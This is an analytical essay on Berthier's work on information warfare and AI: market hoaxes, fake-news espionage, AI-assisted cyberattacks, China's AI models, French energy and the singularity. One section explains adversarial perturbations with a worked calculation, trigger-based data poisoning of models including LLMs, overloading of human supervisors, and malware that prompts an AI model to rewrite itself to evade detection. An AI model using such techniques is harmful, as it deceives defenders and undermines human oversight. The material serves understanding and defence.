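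Bloomberg and Dow Jones picked up the release within two minutes. Vinci's spokesperson began denying it at 16:10, and the exchange suspended trading at 16:15. By then the share had lost 18.28%, according to AMF's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), a ruling by the French market regulator. EGE (2018), a Paris school of economic warfare, describes the fall as 7 billion euros in 7 minutes, from a starting value of 36 billion. A fall of 18.28% would be 6.6 billion, so the 7 billion figure is rounded up. The share recovered most of the loss that afternoon and closed almost 4% down (AMF, 2017), a fall of about 1.4 billion euros.

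Berthier says a hoaxcrash lasts five to seven minutes and concludes that only an algorithm can respond in time. He had a commercial reason to think so, since the same slides promote HoaxDetect, software that would give news agencies a truthfulness score for each incoming press release, and HoaxBlock, which would distribute genuine releases through a blockchain.

The timing partly supports him. Vinci writes that the agencies repeated its denial immediately, but according to the AMF, Bloomberg withdrew its dispatches and published corrections only between 16:14 and 16:16, after the share price had collapsed. Still, the forgery worked because agencies published it within a minute or two. Calling Vinci before publication would probably have stopped it without any new software, though such checks would also delay true news by a few minutes.

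The French authorities held Bloomberg responsible for publishing. The regulator fined it five million euros in 2019, and the Paris Court of Appeal cut this to three million in 2021, according to the AMF. In its *Ruling of the Commercial, Financial and Economic Chamber* (2024), the Cour de cassation accepted the smaller fine as necessary and proportionate. RCFP (2021), an American press-freedom group, had backed Bloomberg in a letter, complaining that the regulator pursued only Bloomberg despite recognising the agency's good faith.

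The same letter noted that nobody had ever identified the forgers. Berthier's table of motives attributes the Vinci hoax to financial speculation, but without a known culprit, that motive is a guess. Someone may have made a great deal of money from the crash, but a third false release that afternoon contained an anonymous claim of responsibility, which Vinci called a "pseudo-claim".

HoaxBlock might have exposed this forgery if agencies had refused every release that didn't come through it. It would not have helped with the tweet about the White House, because that came from the news agency's real account.

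### Newscaster

In Newscaster, a slower operation, spies ran a bogus news organisation called NewsOnAir.org from 2011 and filled it with articles copied from real media such as Reuters and the BBC. They also ran dozens of fake accounts, many for supposed NewsOnAir.org staff, and impersonated at least two real journalists. Through these accounts they befriended American military personnel, diplomats, congressional staff and defence contractors on social networks, then tried to steal their email passwords. The security company iSight Partners exposed the operation in May 2014 (Lever, 2014, *Iran cyberspies created fake news website, researchers say*).

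Berthier attributes the targets' trust to duration and consistency. Maintaining fake profiles is worth the effort because a supposed journalist with three years of articles and a circle of colleagues looks much more real than a new account.

There is no figure for the losses, and iSight called the impact hard to assess. It counted more than 2,000 people as targets, but not necessarily all of them gave up a password. It inferred "at least marginal success" from how long the spies kept going.

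Berthier's formalism makes it easy to see a gap in the evidence on who was responsible. The site's registration was Iranian, its IP addresses appeared to be Iranian too, and one password was in Persian. These clues concern the system but don't identify the person behind it, and iSight conceded that it had little information on the ultimate sponsor. People who could invent dozens of journalists could also have planted a Persian password, though keeping up an Iranian disguise for three years would have taken a lot of effort.

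### AI in defence and attack

Berthier discusses AI in cybersecurity in an undated interview with Silicon Luxembourg. The interview gives his earlier title at Saint-Cyr, so it probably predates mid-2020.

Berthier describes defensive software that learns how a network normally behaves. It reduces millions of small events to about a dozen warnings of serious threats, without needing a database of known attacks. If an employee who opens twenty files a day suddenly copies fifty thousand, the software can raise an alarm or block the transfer. He thinks such a system could stop leaks like those published by WikiLeaks.

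Getting down to a dozen warnings is hard. On a network with ten million events a day, software that wrongly flags one event in 100,000 produces a hundred false alarms. To keep them to about ten, it can wrongly flag only one event in a million. The software may also miss a patient thief, because copying twenty files a day may never look abnormal.

Berthier says hackers have begun using AI to industrialise their work and evade defences. They add a learning component to malware so it can choose the right moment to attack. The AI can also hide traces of the attack, which makes it harder for investigators to attribute.

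### Attacks on AI systems

The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *AI & cybersecurity* notes that AI systems are open to ordinary computer attacks as well as some new ones. Berthier's own examples mostly concern drones whose cameras or sensors an enemy deceives. The fullest French treatment of such attacks from his circle is Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a 169-page white paper written with the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber. Berthier heads a group at Hub France IA but is not named as one of the paper's coordinators, contributors or reviewers.

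In an **adversarial attack**, someone alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. Take a very simple program that looks for trucks in photographs of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "truck". An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, each by a small amount, *ε*. The total then falls by

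*ε* × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀₀|)

If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and *ε* is 0.01, the total falls by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A truck that scored 8 now scores −2, so the program no longer recognises it. Yet no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the full range, and a person would see the same truck. Modern image recognition is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but many tiny changes can add up in the same way.

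**Data poisoning** happens earlier, during training. If an attacker adds photographs of trucks with a yellow sticker to the training data and labels them "bus", the model may learn that the sticker means "bus". It then performs normally in tests and fails only when it is shown a truck with a yellow sticker.

ANSSI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showing that 250 malicious documents can be enough to poison a large language model, however large its training set. In a collection of a billion documents, that is one in four million. ANSSI knew of no actual poisoning incident, but defenders can't rely on the size of the training set for protection. A set of 250 planted documents comes close to what Berthier calls a fictitious data architecture, with a model as its target.

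The defences in the Hub France IA paper include encrypting the data and adding randomness to the training set. The paper also lists attacks that overload an AI system's human supervisors. An L3 robot would be vulnerable to this, because an enemy could present it with so many possible targets that its supervisor started approving shots without looking.

### How Berthier's forecasts have held up

Later evidence supports Berthier's claim about industrialised attacks. According to ANSSI, Google reported in January 2025 that groups with suspected links to four states had used its Gemini model, including at least twenty tied to China and ten to Iran. The agency finds that generative AI lets attackers of all kinds work faster and therefore on a larger scale.

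The ALETHEION slides also forecast that detectors of false data would have to cover images and video. Berthier's concern at the time was CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a company's boss and orders an employee to transfer money. He counted 2,300 complaints from French companies since 2013 and losses of more than 500 million euros. In 2018 EGE thought this fraud had passed its peak because finance departments had learned to recognise it. Video and voice fakes have since revived it. Criminals can now hire a deepfake service for a few tens of dollars, and Hub France IA considers CEO fraud the best-known use of deepfakes.

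The evidence for autonomous malware is weaker. The nearest example in ANSSI's report is Promptflux, malicious code that includes a function that prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code so that security software won't recognise it. This is the kind of AI evasion Berthier described, but it runs on a fixed schedule, and ANSSI gives no example of malware that chooses when to act.

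The agency also does not show AI being used to erase evidence after an attack. It says that observing how attackers interact with their targets is a poor way to judge their progress with AI, and it can say only that several malicious websites seem to have been generated by AI. Attribution is therefore difficult even when nobody has used AI to hide evidence, because a finished web page doesn't show which algorithm wrote it.

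As of February 2026, ANSSI itself had not identified any AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack alone, but it considered full or nearly full automation plausible in the short or medium term. In the interview, Berthier described a more limited role for AI, in which it handles only parts of an attack, such as choosing when to strike.

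## The United States, China, French autonomy and the singularity

Berthier also comments on which countries lead in AI and where the technology is heading. His opinions on these subjects are harder to establish than those on weapons, because he often comments in joint pieces for Atlantico, whose headlines and introductions can't safely be read as his own words.

Atlantico's *Kimi K3* (2026), published on 18 July under the names of Berthier and the cybersecurity specialist Benoît Grunemwald, is about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its introduction places the Chinese in the lead alongside the American technology giants, a claim Atlantico does not attribute to either man. The claim is fairly accurate for model performance, but a strong model is not evidence of equal computing capacity.

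### Has China caught up?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with 1.6 trillion for a model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines.

The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the boldest claim. It reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and cost substantially less. But Moonshot itself conceded that K3 was still behind both American models, according to Begeek's *Moonshot AI fait trembler la Silicon Valley avec Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* likewise puts it just behind them on many benchmarks. So in July China was close behind the United States,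 and ahead in at least one kind of task.

Rakt (2026) reported in *La Chine vient de dépasser ChatGPT* that by 24 October a successor, K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the independent tester Artificial Analysis's list, ahead of every OpenAI and Google model. Public rankings leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

How Moonshot got so close is disputed. *La société chinoise Moonshot AI a « distillé » Fable* reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, alleges that the company "distilled" Fable to develop K3 and obtained advanced Nvidia chips. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The accusation comes from a rival government, so it needs more support than officials saying they have information. If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence of Chinese independence, because imitation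 helps a developer approach a leading model more than it helps surpass one.

None of these results measures computing capacity, the chips and data centres a country uses to train and run its models. A country with less capacity can still produce an excellent model by concentrating its chips on one project or by copying, but it will find it harder to run many experiments at once or to serve hundreds of millions of users. A good Chinese model therefore does not show that chips matter less, although the Nasdaq fell by about 1% after K3's release as investors sold Nvidia and other chip shares. Moonshot may have needed Nvidia's chips to build K3.

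In his earlier writing, Berthier discusses the great powers mainly through the robots and deceptions they use. The 2022 paper covers Russia's Marker robot and American research on the race towards robotic swarms. In *Des traces numériques aux projections algorithmiques*, one section covers China, Sun Tzu and attractive fake profiles, and another describes an influence operation, attributed to Russia, that used such profiles against American soldiers. No text was found in which he ranks China, the United States and Russia in military AI, so it is unclear whether his view has changed.

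### Electricity, chips and French autonomy

His Atlantico author page also lists a piece with Damien Ernst, a Belgian energy specialist, on France's electricity. Its headline translates roughly as "AI's energy needs: France heading for a precipice that it could still avoid". How serious the danger is depends on how much electricity French data centres will use.

According to Enerzine, data centres use about 2% of French electricity. The grid operator RTE expects their consumption to triple by 2035, and Ademe, the French agency for the ecological transition, expects them to reach 8% of the national total by 2050. The Shift Project's *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* argues that carbon neutrality in 2050 requires a cap of around 40 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year for France, even if the electricity is low-carbon. Ifri (2025) expects the largest data centres to reach a capacity of 5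 gigawatts.

If France uses about 450 TWh a year in total, these figures compare as follows.

| | TWh a year |
|---|---|
| French data centres now | 9 |
| French data centres in 2035, if their use triples | 27 |
| The Shift Project's cap for 2050 | 40 |
| A single 5 GW data centre at full power all year | 44 |

The tripling looks manageable because it would add 18 TWh a year, and France has exported far more than that in recent years. But a single data centre of the largest size would exceed the 2050 cap. Ademe's forecast might exceed it too, since 8% of today's consumption is 36 TWh, and 8% of 600 TWh in a more electrified country would be 48 TWh.

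The more immediate difficulty is connecting each new site to the local grid. A data centre uses 2,000 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, at least ten times as much as an ordinary building, so it needs a large connection. A national electricity surplus doesn't help a developer who has to wait years for a power line. "Precipice" therefore seems too strong a word for total supply up to 2035, though it could describe what happens to a project without a connection.

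These figures also cover all data centres, and AI was still a small part of them at the start of 2025. Ifri put data centres at 1 to 1.3% of world electricity use and AI at less than 0.2%. AI's share has probably grown since, and France's 109 billion euros of announced investments would increase it further.

Electricity alone would not make France independent. The country depends on foreign suppliers for graphics processors, other semiconductors and large-scale cloud computing, according to EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*. A French data centre using American chips would keep data in France, but the US government could still restrict the supply of new chips.

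EGE proposes "targeted sovereignty". Because France cannot match the United States or China in mass, it would protect its sensitive data, certify how it trains and updates military models, audit its weapons' onboard software and keep people in control where mistakes matter most. This is a reasonable plan for a country with limited money, although it gives France more control over its existing systems than capacity to build new ones. EGE also says France voluntarily limits its weapons to level L4. If EGE means L4 as Berthier defines it, it reads French doctrine as allowing a robot to fire by itself under supervision. Pribetich does not describe the French approach that way.

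A French ministry could also run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own servers, without sending any documents to China or the United States. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, so the ministry would need at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. It would also have to trust a model it had not trained, and downloading the parameters would not reveal whether anyone had poisoned the training data.

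### Converging technologies

Berthier sets out his longer view of technology in the roughly ten-page epilogue to the 2018 book. The epilogue begins with entropy and then turns to NBIC convergence, the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science are merging and speeding each other up. For example, a brain implant for a paralysed patient needs tiny electrodes, knowledge of how living tissue reacts to them, software to decode the signals and a theory of how the brain plans a movement. Progress in any of the four can improve the implant.

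The epilogue then covers CKTS, M-I and DIADEH. CKTS usually stands for "convergence of knowledge, technology and society", a broader programme that American researchers proposed as a successor to NBIC. M-I and DIADEH are not standard abbreviations, and the chapter's headings don't explain them.

Berthier ends the epilogue by relating these convergences to the global algorithmic projection, everything that a person has left on every system. Personal AI agents now make that link more concrete. Atlantico's *IA* (2026), a piece by Berthier and the ethics teacher Emmanuel Goffi, is about Muse, Meta's assistant. The question in its introduction is whether people who let such agents act for them are also handing over their judgment and memory. To organise someone's life, an agent needs access to their messages, calendar, purchases and travel. It would gather much of a projection that used to be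 scattered over dozens of systems, which would be convenient for the user but would also make the agent very useful to anyone trying to steal that data.

Convergence is also central to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*, which does not discuss Berthier, objects that fifty years of progress have taught researchers much more about the brain but have produced few treatments. If knowledge of the brain turns into medicine this slowly, faster computers may not speed up all four NBIC fields, because clinical trials and biological processes would still take time. The article goes too far in calling all transhumanist predictions false, since the dates given for some have not yet arrived. But its point about medicine is a good reason to doubt that the four fields will advance together.

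### The singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence improves itself faster than people can follow or control. It requires only AI that can do AI research. No text has been found in which Berthier says whether he expects a singularity, when or how it would happen, or what conflict it might cause. Nor has any been found that gives his view of transhumanism, though he may well have written about either subject.

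The usual mechanism is a feedback loop. Suppose researchers take 12 months to build the first generation of an AI that does research. Each generation works *s* times as fast as the one before, but the next improvement is *d* times as hard to find. The time between generations is then multiplied by *r* = *d*/*s* at each step, and the total time for all of them is

12 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 12/(1 − *r*) months, if *r* < 1

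If speed doubles with each generation and difficulty does not change, *r* is 0.5 and an unlimited number of generations fit into 24 months. If difficulty also doubles, *r* is 1, every generation takes a year and there is no singularity. Real research would hit physical limits long before an infinite number of generations, but much of the disagreement about a singularity is over whether *r* is below 1.

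Berthier comes closest to this subject in a piece on mathematics, Atlantico's *De la démonstration à la vérification, comment l'IA redéfinit la recherche mathématique* (2026). Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin had said he wept after OpenAI published hundreds of results on open problems. Berthier and his co-contributor, the engineer Charaf Louhmadi, think AI is transforming research without making it useless. In their view, the valuable work moves to choosing questions, checking results and understanding them, provided that institutions adapt.

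If people do keep those jobs, they also slow the loop down. Suppose they need one month to choose the aims of each generation and check it. The time between generations then cannot fall below a month, however fast the machines become, so the sum of these intervals no longer has a finite limit. Progress could still be extremely fast, at up to twelve generations a year, but people would have examined every generation.

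But checking may not remain human work. Software such as Lean already verifies formal proofs line by line, so people only need to confirm that the theorem means what they intended. There is no equivalent proof that a new AI system is safe, so human checks matter more there, but cutting them could also save a hurried company the most time. Speed is a reason to leave decisions to software, as in Berthier's account of super swarms, and two AI companies or states racing to build the next model might skip the month of checking.
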